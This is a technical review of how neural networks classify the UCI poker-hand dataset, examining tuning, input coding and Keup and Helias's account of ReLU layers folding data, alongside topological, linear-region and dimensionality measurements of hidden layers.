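The papers report different amounts of tuning. Yang and colleagues used one architecture for all their datasets and called their comparison "only an indicative result" because every model had adjustable settings. Arık and Pfister reused Yang and colleagues' settings for the ordinary network but tuned TabNet and the three boosted-tree programs. Si and colleagues searched over settings for every model. Uneven tuning is common. According to *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023), nearly all earlier comparisons on tabular data used fewer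 than 50 datasets or did not tune their baselines properly.

Cambronero's results are the best evidence that settings matter on this dataset. He trained all his networks on the standard training file with the same integer codes, and their accuracy rose from 59% to over 95% as he changed the architecture and training settings. A network with two layers of 100 neurons and settings he had chosen one at a time reached a macro F1 of only 0.25, so size alone was not enough. Results improved when he searched over several settings together, which led him to a third layer and a learning rate ten times higher.

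The training sets also differed greatly in size. Si and colleagues split the whole file at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Their networks learned from about 820,000 rows, 33 times as many as in the standard training file. Based on the class counts, those rows would include about 3,180 straights instead of 93, and about 189 fours of a kind instead of six. Arık and Pfister do not state the size of their training set, but they held out 6,000 rows for tuning, which suggests they used the standard file of 25,010 rows.

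It is unclear how much the extra rows helped, because nobody in these papers trained the same ordinary network on both amounts of data. Cambronero's result shows that 25,010 rows are enough to get well past 50%. More rows or better settings may explain the remaining gap to 99.70%. Results for the other models are mixed, since XGBoost scored 4.5 points higher with the larger training set but TabNet did not improve. The random split also has more overlap between training and test hands. About 27% of its test hands should contain the same five cards as some training row, usually in another order, compared with just under 1% in the standard split.

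Input coding is another possible cause. The distance between two rows of integer codes is almost unrelated to the type of hand. Cambronero measured an average distance of 4.39 between two "nothing" hands, 4.39 between two hands with one pair and 4.4 between two hands with two pairs. A classifier that copies the labels of the nearest training rows got a macro F1 of 0.15. Replacing the codes with counts of each rank and suit raised that score to 0.51 and a decision tree's score from 0.13 to 0.69. With the counts, an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons reached 0.72, and one with two such layers reached about 0.86.

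The 85 input columns that Bhat and colleagues used match one-hot coding, which makes the counts easier to compute. An affine map can get the number of cards of a given rank, c, by adding that rank's five columns, one for each card. Then ReLU(c − 1) + ReLU(c − 2) + ReLU(c − 3) is 1 for a pair, 3 for three equal cards and 6 for four. Summing this over the 13 ranks gives s with 39 neurons and no comparisons between cards.

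Bhat and colleagues' network most often went wrong on two pairs, three of a kind and full houses, whose values of s are 2, 3 and 4. A network that computed something like s imprecisely would confuse hands with such close values, but they did not examine the hidden layer to check whether theirs did this. Their 94.8% accuracy is hard to compare with the others because they changed the mixture of hands and do not describe the mixture in their test data.

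### Models that learn from examples in a prompt

Researchers train a tabular foundation model once, on many artificial datasets, and it can then classify a new table without any change to its weights. The model receives the labelled and unlabelled rows together, much as a language model receives examples in a prompt. In *TabFlex*, Zeng, Dinh and colleagues (2025) tested two such models on OpenML's copy of poker-hand.

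TabFlex scored an AUC of 0.84, and an earlier model, TabPFN, scored 0.72. AUC is the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. For two classes, it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. TabPFN had only 3,000 labelled rows, while TabFlex used all the available training data and still finished in 4.88 seconds.

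Both models were well ahead of the fifth-best conventional method, which scored 0.54. We can learn little from this comparison about what ordinary networks can do, because many of the methods failed to finish on the benchmark's large datasets, and Zeng and colleagues do not name the fifth-best method or give the four scores above it. An AUC also can't be converted into an accuracy, but a model that had learned the rule would score 1, so TabFlex had not inferred it from the examples.

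Some results under the name "poker" are for an easier task, a two-class version that OpenML also distributes. One label means "nothing" and the other covers the nine remaining hands, so a classifier never has to distinguish a pair from a full house. The 30 rank-matching neurons would again classify about 99.41% of hands correctly.

### Studying a network that has not learned the rule

A network with 50% accuracy may still have hidden layers that look interesting. Its neurons respond differently to different cards, PCA finds a certain number of directions, and a linear probe may even detect equal ranks, because probes can score well on random layers. But if the network labels every hand "nothing", none of this activity helps it name a hand. Explaining the activity would show how the network fails, or just how its weights were initialized.

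A network can have high overall accuracy and still fail to recognise rare hands. Suppose a researcher searches a network that is 99.4% accurate for neurons that detect straights and finds none. The network might store the information in a form that the search missed, or it might never recognise a straight. The researcher could distinguish these cases by measuring recall on straights, but not from the published accuracies.

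Rare hands also make measurement harder. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) studies transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained on artificial poker data. It uses probes to look for the type of hand in the activations, but the data contained too few straights and flushes to train accurate probes for them. In the UCI training file, a probe for four of a kind would have six examples. Almost any hidden layer has more neurons than that, so the probe could fit the examples perfectly by chance.

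A classifier needs to be tested on held-out data because it can do well on its training data without learning the rules that define the hands. Cambronero trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws its boundaries from selected training examples, and it correctly identified every straight and every rarer hand in the training set. On the test set, a version with tuned settings identified 5% of the straights, 1% of the full houses and none of the fours of a kind. If a neural network had memorised its five royal flushes in this way, analysing its hidden layers would not reveal the rule for a royal flush, because the network would contain a record of those five rows rather than the rule.

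## What did researchers find inside a network trained on poker hands?

Keup and Helias trained ten small networks on poker hands to test the idea that each hidden layer helps make classes linearly separable by folding the data, or bending it into directions it did not occupy before. If so, many neurons should respond to the classes in a distinctive way, and many did. This supports the idea, but other explanations could account for much of the evidence. The networks also did not fully learn to recognize flushes.

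### How a fold exposes the middle of a line

The simplest example is what Keup and Helias call a one-dimensional egg. The data are points on a line, with one class in the middle (the yolk) and the other at both ends (the white). Suppose the line runs from −3 to 3 and the yolk is everything between −1 and 1. No single threshold on x can separate the classes, but two hidden neurons make it possible:

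h₁ = ReLU(x + 3)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

| x | Class | Preactivations | Hidden point (h₁, h₂) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | White | (0, −3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| −2 | White | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| −½ | Yolk | (2½, −½) | (2½, 0) | 2½ |
| ½ | Yolk | (3½, ½) | (3½, ½) | 2½ |
| 2 | White | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | White | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | 0 |

The affine map places the line at a slant in a plane. The points still lie on a straight line, so they leave the plane's second dimension unused. The ReLU of the second neuron then raises every negative second coordinate to 0, which bends the line at x = 0. No points merge, because their first coordinates still differ. The yolk now sits at the bend, and the straight cut h₁ − 2h₂ = 2 separates it from both ends.

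A ReLU folds a line of data only if it acts at an oblique angle to the line. If it acted along the line, it would squash points together, as ReLU(x) alone does to every point from −3 to 0. If it acted at right angles to the line, every point would have the same preactivation, so the line would not bend. The matching unit in the hand-built poker network is a set of these folds, which bend the line of rank differences at −1, 0 and 1 so that a flat cut can separate 0 from the other differences.

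Some researchers use "folding" in a slightly different sense. *A simple geometric proof for the benefit of depth in ReLU networks* (2021), following earlier work by Montúfar and colleagues, defines it as mapping one part of the input space onto another, as the absolute value maps negative numbers onto positive ones. In the egg example, the hidden layer maps −2 and 2 to different points, and only the output, h₁ − 2h₂ = 3 − |x|, gives them the same value.

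### Three neurons for a two-dimensional egg

In the two-dimensional egg, the yolk is a disc and the white is a ring around it. Keup and Helias found that one hidden layer of three neurons nearly separates the two. A flat cut through the folded data correctly classified 100% of the points in the yolk and 96.8% of those in the white.

A simple set of weights shows how this can work. For a point (x, y), let

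h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−½x + (√3/2)y)

h₃ = ReLU(−½x − (√3/2)y)

The three preactivations always add up to 0, so the affine map places the egg on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The ReLUs push this sheet into a corner, like the one where two walls meet the floor of a room, with the centre of the egg at the corner point. The plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 1 then cuts off the corner.

In the original plane, this cut is a regular hexagon that just encloses a circle of radius 1. If the yolk fills that circle and the white extends evenly to radius 2, the hexagon contains the whole yolk and misclassifies only the slivers of white between it and the circle. Recall on the white is 96.6%, close to the figure Keup and Helias report. More neurons would add more folds and bring the boundary closer to a circle.

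These weights merge some points. In half of the plane, two of the three preactivations are negative, so only one coordinate is nonzero and different points can map to the same point. A single fold merges nothing, but after one ReLU bends the sheet, part of it may lie along the direction in which the next ReLU acts. The merging does little harm here because nearly all the merged points have the same class.

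Keup and Helias state that N + 1 neurons in one layer can approximately solve an N-dimensional egg problem. Further layers fold an already folded object, as in origami, so the number of bent edges can grow exponentially with the number of folds.

### The link to paper folding

A theorem about paper folding resembles this process. Erik Demaine's *The Fold-and-Cut Problem* explains that folding a sheet of paper flat, making one complete straight cut and unfolding the pieces can produce any pattern of straight cuts, including several separate polygons or one polygon inside another. He, Martin Demaine and Anna Lubiw proved this with one method, and he later found another with a different group.

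The flat boundary in a classifier's last hidden layer corresponds to the cut. Keup and Helias conjecture that extending the theorem to any number of dimensions could explain why wide ReLU networks can approximate any function. They call this "an enticing possibility" and leave the proof to future work.

The analogy is inexact. Paper keeps its size when folded, but a network's layers can stretch and shrink the data. The paper also has to lie flat with all the intended cuts exactly on top of one another, whereas Keup and Helias expect that a wide network would not need such precise alignment. Mathematicians have already proved, without using folds, that wide networks can approximate any continuous function. A proof of the conjecture would give a new explanation of that result.

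### What a network can do without spare directions

Folding requires a layer with more directions than the data occupy. Keup and Helias identified two other ways to increase separability when there are no spare directions, and both are much less efficient.

One method uses shear. In a network two neurons wide, the two-dimensional egg fills the plane, so a ReLU that cuts through the white will push its points towards the yolk. But if the two neurons' cutting lines meet at an oblique angle, the direction a point moves depends on whether it crosses one line or both. A layer can squash one slice of the white into a small area, and the next layer can move this area to the side while cutting another slice. Repeating this shaves off the white until a straight line can reach the yolk.

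The network that Keup and Helias show needed seven layers to cut around the yolk, compared with one layer of three neurons for folding. Each layer had the same weights and biases, so the same two neurons could make all the cuts by taking their own outputs back as inputs. The number of layers grows quickly with dimension. In a three-dimensional egg, each layer can still remove only one slice, so the cuts have to spiral around the yolk.

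Narrow networks also have proven limits. Johnson (2018) proved in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* that networks with hidden layers no wider than the input, however deep, cannot approximate a function that takes some value only on a closed curve such as a circle. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) showed in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that every connected region that a network of this width assigns to a class must extend to infinity. The seven-layer network's yolk region must therefore cross the white somewhere, so the network can classify all the data correctly only if no data points lie where it crosses.

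Keup and Helias cite Johnson's theorem as consistent with their view that networks need extra dimensions. However, the theorem does not show that a poker network needs hidden layers wider than ten neurons, because poker has a finite set of inputs. Johnson points out that any function on a discrete set can be extended to the whole space in a way that satisfies his constraint.

The other method is compressive folding. The network places its cutting planes as it would for a fold, but it has no spare direction, so the points on the negative side collapse onto the plane. This loses information, though it can straighten one corner in the boundary between two classes. Any single corner must turn by less than 90 degrees, and the corners along a path must turn by less than 180 degrees in total. Compressive folding can therefore handle a boundary shaped like half a circle but not a full circle.

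Keup and Helias acknowledge that they have not rigorously calculated how much less efficient these methods are, which would require assumptions about what realistic data look like. They instead suggest an experiment that restricts a network's weights to normal matrices, which rule out shear. If the network still trained well, it could not have needed shear.

### The poker networks

Keup and Helias give four reasons for choosing poker-hand. A linear classifier scores close to chance on it, so a successful network has to make the classes more separable. Convolutional networks, which are designed for data such as images, have no advantage on it, so the experiment could use fully connected networks. The dataset is too complex to visualise but simple enough to understand in theory. Finally, they were not studying generalisation, so they could train on what they call the exhaustive dataset.

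Each network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and ten outputs, with 12,210 weights and biases in total. Keup and Helias trained each network on about a million rows in batches of 500, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 50 passes through the data and 0.01 for the next 50. This comes to roughly 200,000 updates per network.

The network in Keup and Helias's figures reached 100% training accuracy on every class except flushes, straight flushes and royal flushes (labels 5, 8 and 9). Across the ten networks, the macro F1 averaged 0.97 without those three classes. A network that recognised all equal ranks but no straights would score at most 0.86 on the remaining seven classes, so the networks must usually have recognised straights too. Keup and Helias write that they focus on the first seven classes, which would include flushes, but their score excludes flushes and includes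 four of a kind.

These scores are on the training data, a million rows that make up essentially the whole UCI file and about 0.3% of all ordered hands. With around 80 rows per parameter, a network could not simply have stored every row's label, so it probably learned something general about equal ranks. Its accuracy on the other 99.7% of hands is unknown, as is whether it learned the exact rule for any class.

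### More directions after the ReLU

Keup and Helias used PCA to count the directions along which the data varied in each layer, before and after the ReLU. The count rose strongly across the ReLU in both hidden layers, so the ReLUs must have transformed the data nonlinearly.

The rising count confirms that the networks fold their inputs, but not that the folds help with classification. ReLUs with random weights also bend the data into new directions, so the count would rise in an untrained network too. The other measurements therefore test whether the folds occur where they are useful for classification.

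### Neurons with two peaks

A useful fold should be visible in the preactivations of the neuron that makes it. In the one-dimensional egg, the yolk's preactivations in the second neuron are near 0, where the bend is, while the white's are well below 0 at one end and well above 0 at the other. A histogram of the white's preactivations would therefore have two peaks with a gap around 0, and the yolk's would have a single peak in that gap.

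Keup and Helias call such a histogram, for one neuron and one class, a tuning curve, a neuroscience term for how strongly a nerve cell responds to different stimuli. They use preactivations because the ReLU turns every negative value into 0, which would hide one of the peaks.

In the trained poker networks, many tuning curves had two or more peaks, and the class that dominated the histogram often changed near 0. In an untrained network, the tuning curves were close to a normal distribution, with one central peak. Keup and Helias had predicted this difference.

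The researchers also draw a lesson for neuroscience. Neuroscientists have traditionally looked for nerve cells that respond to a single class of stimulus, but many cells respond to a mixture. If brains use folding, mixed responses should appear in a layer that makes classes separable. A cell that reads that layer's output could still respond to only one class.

To compare all the neurons, Keup and Helias used the dip statistic, a measure of how far a distribution is from having a single peak. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) defines it using a curve that shows the share of the data at or below each value. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter afterwards. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the curve for the data and the closest curve of that shape.

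The dip of a sample of n values ranges from 1/(2n) to 0.25, according to Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*. A sample reaches the maximum when half its values are 0 and half are 1. For two-pair hands, trained neurons tended to have clearly larger dips than neurons in a random layer.

### Are the peaks a sign of folding?

The dataset's card encoding can produce several peaks without any useful fold. The inputs are whole numbers, and a suit column has only four possible values. A neuron that copied one suit column would have four equally tall peaks and a dip of about 0.125, half the maximum. An untrained neuron gives random weights to all ten columns, which blurs the separate values into a smooth curve. Training could therefore raise the dip simply by concentrating a neuron's weights on a few columns.

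Keup and Helias list this problem among the limitations of their work. They attribute the many peaks in some curves to the categorical data and argue that the important feature is the central one, near 0, which some classes have and others lack. The hand-built matching unit shows why this feature is a better test. One of its neurons receives the difference between the ranks of two cards. That difference is never 0 in a "nothing" hand but is 0 in a tenth of one-pair hands, so only the "nothing" curve has a gap at the bend. The peaks at the other whole numbers come from the coding.

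The dip statistic cannot distinguish these effects, because it measures departures from a single peak anywhere in the distribution. A gap at a preactivation of 20 would count as much as a gap at 0, although only the gap at 0 would suggest a useful fold. A more direct measure would compare how often each class falls close to 0. Researchers could also compare the trained neurons with random ones that likewise depend on only a few columns.

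Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) warn that the interpretation of the dip depends strongly on sample size, and that in large samples the test rejects the hypothesis of a single peak even when the data deviate from it only slightly. The UCI file has 48,828 two-pair hands but only 236 four-of-a-kind hands. If both classes were random samples from a uniform distribution, the dip would typically be about 14 times larger for four of a kind. This difference in sample size would affect comparisons of dips between classes, but not comparisons of trained and untrained neurons on the same class, such as the one Keup and Helias made for two pairs.

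### The angles of the folds

A neuron's ReLU can fold the data only if it acts at an angle between 0 and 90 degrees to them, so Keup and Helias also measured these angles. Neurons with large dips tended to have intermediate angles, as the theory predicts, but their distribution of angles did not differ from that of neurons with small dips.

Keup and Helias suggest that the layers were too narrow for the angles to be informative. In a very wide layer, random angles would cluster near 90 degrees and any neuron that training had turned towards the data would stand out. In a layer of 100 neurons, random angles are already intermediate. Training may also have left unnecessary folds in place because they do no harm.

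Geometry limits what the angles could have shown. If they are measured within the layer's own preactivation space, as the random baseline implies, their squared cosines add up to the number of directions that the layer's preactivations occupy. The first hidden layer receives ten directions and has 100 neurons, so the average squared cosine is 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees. Training does not change this average as long as the preactivations still occupy ten directions.

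No angle was close to 0 in either layer, and Keup and Helias conclude that separation by shear alone played no role in these networks. That seems right, but it may be weak evidence about which solutions training favors. Shear allows separation without spare directions, but the first hidden layer had 90 of them, so angles close to 0 would be unlikely there even with random weights.

In the second hidden layer, all the angles were higher after training than before, which Keup and Helias find striking. By the same geometry, higher angles mean that the preactivations occupied fewer directions than in the untrained network. So training may have reduced the number of directions that reach the second layer, even though the ReLUs in a trained network add directions.

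### What happens when neurons are silenced

Keup and Helias also silenced ten neurons at a time and measured the loss of macro F1. They counted a neuron as having a large dip if its dip for at least one class was above the highest dip in a random layer. Silencing ten of these neurons reduced the score considerably, while silencing ten with small dips had little effect.

This is the strongest evidence in the experiment because it shows that the networks rely on neurons with the predicted tuning curves. But it does not show that the folds make those neurons important. A neuron that training had barely changed would keep its random weights, single-peaked tuning curves and small dip, and the network would probably not depend on it much. Silencing would therefore give the same result even if large dips were just a sign that training had changed a neuron.

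A neuron can also be essential without folding anything. In the hand-built network, one neuron adds 72 to a weighted sum of the ranks. The result is never negative, so the neuron's ReLU always leaves it unchanged, but silencing the neuron would make the network miss every straight except those from ten to ace.

A more specific test would remove only a neuron's fold, by replacing its ReLU with the straight-line function that best fits its outputs. The neuron would still pass on much of the same information. If the network lost as much accuracy as when the neuron was silenced, the missing fold would be the likely reason.

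Researchers have also looked for folds in other ways. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes folding as elusive in the continuous input space and studies it in the activation space instead.

### Why did the networks not master flushes?

Keup and Helias call flushes, straight flushes and royal flushes "difficult" classes. Straight flushes and royal flushes could be difficult because they are rare, but ordinary flushes are more common than two of the classes that the network in their figures labelled perfectly.

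| Hand | Rows in the UCI file | Depends on suits | 100% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3,978 | Only to exclude straight flushes | Yes |
| Flush | 2,050 | Yes | No |
| Full house | 1,460 | No | Yes |
| Four of a kind | 236 | No | Yes |
| Straight flush | 17 | Yes | No |
| Royal flush | 8 | Yes | No |

All three difficult classes require five cards of the same suit. The networks had enough neurons to check this, since the hand-built network needs only eight in its first hidden layer to detect a flush.

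One possible explanation is that the network can reuse what it learns from one class on others. Neurons that detect equal ranks help classify about half of all hands, so the network has many examples to learn them from. It can then use the same neurons for full houses and four of a kind. Comparing suits helps classify only about 0.2% of hands, so a network that labels every flush "nothing" loses very little accuracy. Straights are also rare, but they depend on differences between ranks, which the network already has to compute.

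The integer codes may add to the difficulty. Ranks run from 1 to 13 and suits only from 1 to 4, so unless a researcher rescales the columns, the ranks have more influence on the preactivations at the start of training. The network with three hidden layers received rescaled codes and reached a macro F1 of about 0.80 on the standard test file. It almost certainly recognised flushes, because otherwise it would have had to be almost perfect on both straights and straight flushes to reach that score. It had just 54 flushes to learn from. Because it also had an extra hidden layer and different training settings, the comparison does not show which change mattered.

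The failure on flushes undermines one of the reasons for using the dataset. Keup and Helias expected networks trained on all the data to learn the true structure of the task, but theirs learned mainly the part that depends on ranks. Their measurements therefore show how a network might separate pairs, triples and straights, but give little evidence of how it would detect a flush.

### How far the experiment reaches

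Keup and Helias present the work as a first step. Their theory covers only fully connected feed-forward networks that classify inputs, and they describe the poker task as relatively small. They would like to test the idea on large image classifiers, which would require extending it to convolutional networks.

Keup and Helias expect folding to work similarly in convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies a set of filters to small patches of an image, so each patch can be treated as the input to a small fully connected network. A three-by-three-pixel patch in one colour channel contains nine numbers, which can vary in at most nine directions. To fold data that vary in all nine, the layer would need at least ten filters. With fewer, they expect it to extract largely linear features.

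## Do other measurements of hidden layers agree with the folding account?

Researchers have also studied hidden layers by counting the pieces and holes in each class, recording which neurons switch on along a path, and estimating each layer's dimensionality. Most results are compatible with folding, but one seems to contradict it. According to Keup and Helias, a fold into a free direction is one-to-one, so different inputs stay different, but Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the ReLU is useful because it is not one-to-one and can collapse many inputs into a single point.

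### Counting pieces and holes

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Naitzat and colleagues used Betti numbers, which count features of this kind. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of holes like the one in a ring, and β₂ the number of enclosed cavities. A disc is one piece with no holes, a ring has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1, and a hollow sphere has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1. A shape's topological complexity is the sum of its Betti numbers.

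A dataset of 500 distinct rows is 500 separate points with no holes. Researchers estimate the shape that the rows came from by joining points that lie within some distance ε of each other and counting the resulting pieces and holes. The counts depend on ε, since a very small value leaves every point separate and a very large one joins them all into one piece. Persistent homology therefore repeats the count over a range of distances and treats the features that last longest as real. Because layers can stretch and shrink the data a great deal, Naitzat and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance as the number of links between two points.

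The main experiments used artificial shapes with known Betti numbers, such as nine discs set into the holes of a larger disc, or nine pairs of interlocked solid rings. They included at least 30 networks for each combination of dataset, layer widths and activation function, and every network classified all its training points correctly. In nearly every case, each class ended up as a single piece without holes.

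ReLU networks simplified the shapes fastest. Networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, simplified them more slowly and occasionally increased the Betti numbers from one layer to the next. The interlocked rings took the most layers to simplify. Most of the change came in the later layers, and in shallower networks it was concentrated in the last few.

### Results on digits, banknotes, pulsars and motors

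Naitzat and colleagues then trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons on four real datasets. Each network had to distinguish one class from the rest, and test accuracy was between 95% and 98%.

| Dataset | Input columns | Rows used | Class followed through the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50, from a PCA of 784 pixels | 70,000 | Zeros |
| UCI Banknotes | 4 statistics of banknote images | 1,200 | Genuine notes |
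| HTRU2 | 8 statistics of radio signals | 3,278 | Pulsars, a type of star |
| UCI Sensorless Drive | 49 electric currents | 10,600 | One type of motor defect |

The last three are small tables, but unlike poker-hand they hold continuous measurements, so their possible inputs cannot all be listed. They have no known rule, and the true Betti numbers of their classes are unknown.

For the MNIST zeros, the estimated complexity at ε = 1.5 fell as shown below. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by 0.2, whereas ReLU replaces them with 0.

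| Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |

These numbers depend heavily on ε. At ε = 2.5 the complexity of the input was only 6, and at ε = 3.5 it was already 1, leaving nothing to simplify.

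On Banknotes, both kinds of network removed all the holes. The ReLU network also reduced the genuine notes to one piece, while the tanh network left them in two. ReLU networks simplified the data faster on HTRU2 and Sensorless Drive as well. The HTRU2 estimates are rough because they describe a shape in eight dimensions using only the test rows, which contained about 330 pulsars.

### How depth multiplies linear regions

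A ReLU network computes a single affine map for all inputs that activate the same neurons. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which this map stays the same, so the network's output can bend only at the borders between regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how extra layers can multiply the number of regions. A simple version of their construction uses two neurons in each layer:

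t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

As x goes from 0 to 2, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Because t is the same at x = 0.3 and x = 1.7, the next layer gives the same output for both, and any bend it makes at one also appears at the other. If the next layer applies the same function to 2t, its output rises and falls twice, which gives four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21 along a line.

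This is folding as Montúfar and colleagues use the term, where the network maps one part of the input onto another. As in the one-dimensional egg, the ReLUs give different outputs for 0.3 and 1.7, and only the next layer's weights map them to the same value.

In general, take n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_L neurons, none narrower than the input. Let S(n) be the largest number of regions that a single hidden layer of n neurons can make, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, n₀). Montúfar and colleagues proved that some choice of weights gives at least

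⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋^n₀ × S(n_L)

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. No network with N hidden neurons can have more than 2^N.

For a network like the poker networks, with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this comes to 10¹⁰ × S(100), or about 1.9 × 10²³ regions. A single hidden layer with all 200 neurons could make at most 2.4 × 10¹⁶ regions. Both numbers are far larger than the 311,875,200 ordered hands, so in a network near either limit, almost all regions would contain no hands.

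Actual networks usually have far fewer regions than these maximums. According to Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the density of borders between regions in a randomly initialised network grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not exponentially. Hanin and Rolnick also found experimentally that the density stayed close to this level throughout training. So Montúfar and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that trained networks have as many regions as their depth allows.

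### On and off patterns along a straight path

*On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* uses these regions to measure folding. For each input, it records an activation pattern, a string with a 1 for every hidden neuron that is active and a 0 for every other. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. As an input moves along a straight path, its ordinary distance from the start keeps growing, but the Hamming distance may shrink. The space-folding measure is

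χ = 1 − (largest Hamming distance from the start) / (total Hamming distance travelled)

In the one-dimensional egg, for example, the first hidden layer has the neurons h₁ = ReLU(x + 3) and h₂ = ReLU(x). If a second layer has one neuron, ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ − 2), that neuron is active only in the yolk.

| x | Class | Pattern | Distance from the start | Distance from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
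| −2 | White | 100 | 0 | |
| −½ | Yolk | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | Yolk | 111 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | White | 110 | 1 | 1 |

The largest distance from the start is 2 and the total is 3, so χ = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The distance falls at the end because the third neuron switches off again.

Without that neuron, the patterns would be 10, 10, 11 and 11, and χ would be 0, as it is for any network with one hidden layer, even though the first two neurons make the fold. χ is above 0 only if some neuron switches at least twice. A first-layer neuron can switch at most once along a straight path, because its preactivation changes at a constant rate. χ therefore can't detect a fold in the first hidden layer by itself. It detects deeper neurons that use earlier folds to respond in the same way to separate parts of the path.

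*On Space Folds* first applies the measure, χ, to CantorNet, a hand-built network whose jagged class boundary repeats at ever smaller scales. On the example paths, χ was 0.5 for the simplest version and about 0.7 for a more jagged one. The other experiments used MNIST networks with 60 hidden neurons, arranged in layers ranging from two of 30 to ten of six. Typical values of χ rose with depth (correlation 0.987).

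This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from six architectures and one random seed, the one for which training worked best. Poorly trained networks folded less, which the paper presents as a hint that folding helps networks generalise. But the deepest network reached only about 85% accuracy, compared with over 95% for networks with up to five layers, so more folding did not mean higher accuracy.

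Larger networks folded along more paths, but the strength of the folding, measured by χ, barely changed. The share of paths with any folding rose from 35% to 97% when two-layer networks grew from 30 to 300 neurons per layer, and from 44% to 99% when three-layer networks grew from 20 to 200 neurons per layer.

In *The Space Between*, Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) adapted the measure to smooth activation functions by recording only whether each activation is positive. They also showed that χ depends on the direction of travel. For example, the path 000, 111, 001 gives 0.4 forwards and 0.6 backwards. Because evenly spaced steps can miss small regions, they proposed a sampling method that shortens its step until, where possible, only one neuron switches at a time. They suggested rewarding networks for folding during training, but have not tested this.

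Lewandowski and colleagues state that χ is 0 exactly when the Hamming distance from the start never falls. This is true if neurons switch one at a time, but can fail if several switch together. Along the path 000, 100, 010, the distances from the start are 0, 1 and 1, yet χ = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The measure would be awkward to apply to poker hands. A straight path between two hands passes through cards with fractional ranks and suits, much as a straight path between two digits passes through blended images. A high χ could therefore reflect how the network transforms these in-between inputs rather than how it transforms real hands.

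### Expansion and then compression

In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class separately. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although PCA counts three directions. The estimates used both the distances between neighbouring points and longer distances measured through the data.

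In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and another trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the dimension of the hidden representations rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. On average, ReLUs multiplied the dimension by 1.16 ± 0.19, and most of the compression came from the weight matrices. Before training, the CIFAR-10 network's local dimension, which is based on neighbouring points, rose almost steadily from layer to layer, so training produced the drop in the last layers.

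Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that the compression comes from noise that training on small random batches adds to the weights. In a simplified model with noise in the output weights, the average effect of the noise is a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared hidden activations. The network can reduce this penalty by shrinking any hidden activity that doesn't affect its predictions.

Keup and Helias predict from these results that neurons with two-peaked tuning curves should become more common up to the layer with the highest dimensionality and less common after it, because folding no longer helps once the network starts to compress. They describe their supplementary figures as a first validation of this prediction.

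The two papers measure different kinds of expansion, however. Bending a line raises the PCA count that Keup and Helias used, but not the line's intrinsic dimension. No layer of a ReLU network can raise the true intrinsic dimension of its input, so the increases that Recanatesi and colleagues found must come from how the estimates work. They point out that a sheet of paper is three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules and two-dimensional at larger scales. Similarly, a layer that magnifies small variations in the data can raise the estimate without creating new dimensions.

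*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests compression more directly by measuring how accurately a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output in image classifiers such as VGG16, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. Accuracy fell as the layer's effective compression rose, with correlations from −0.55 to −0.91. Effective compression accounts for inputs that occupy only some of their available directions. In layers that did not compress their inputs by this measure, reconstruction was almost perfect at any depth. This supports the idea that layers with enough room keep different inputs distinct, although a few inputs could still merge without lowering the average much.

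### Do ReLUs merge points?

Folding and topological simplification can both happen in the same network, because they can take place at different steps. The egg, with its yolk between −1 and 1, shows how:

| | Preactivations | After the ReLUs | Output, h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the classes linearly separable? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pieces of white (β₀) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Directions counted by PCA | 1 | 2 | 1 |
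| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |

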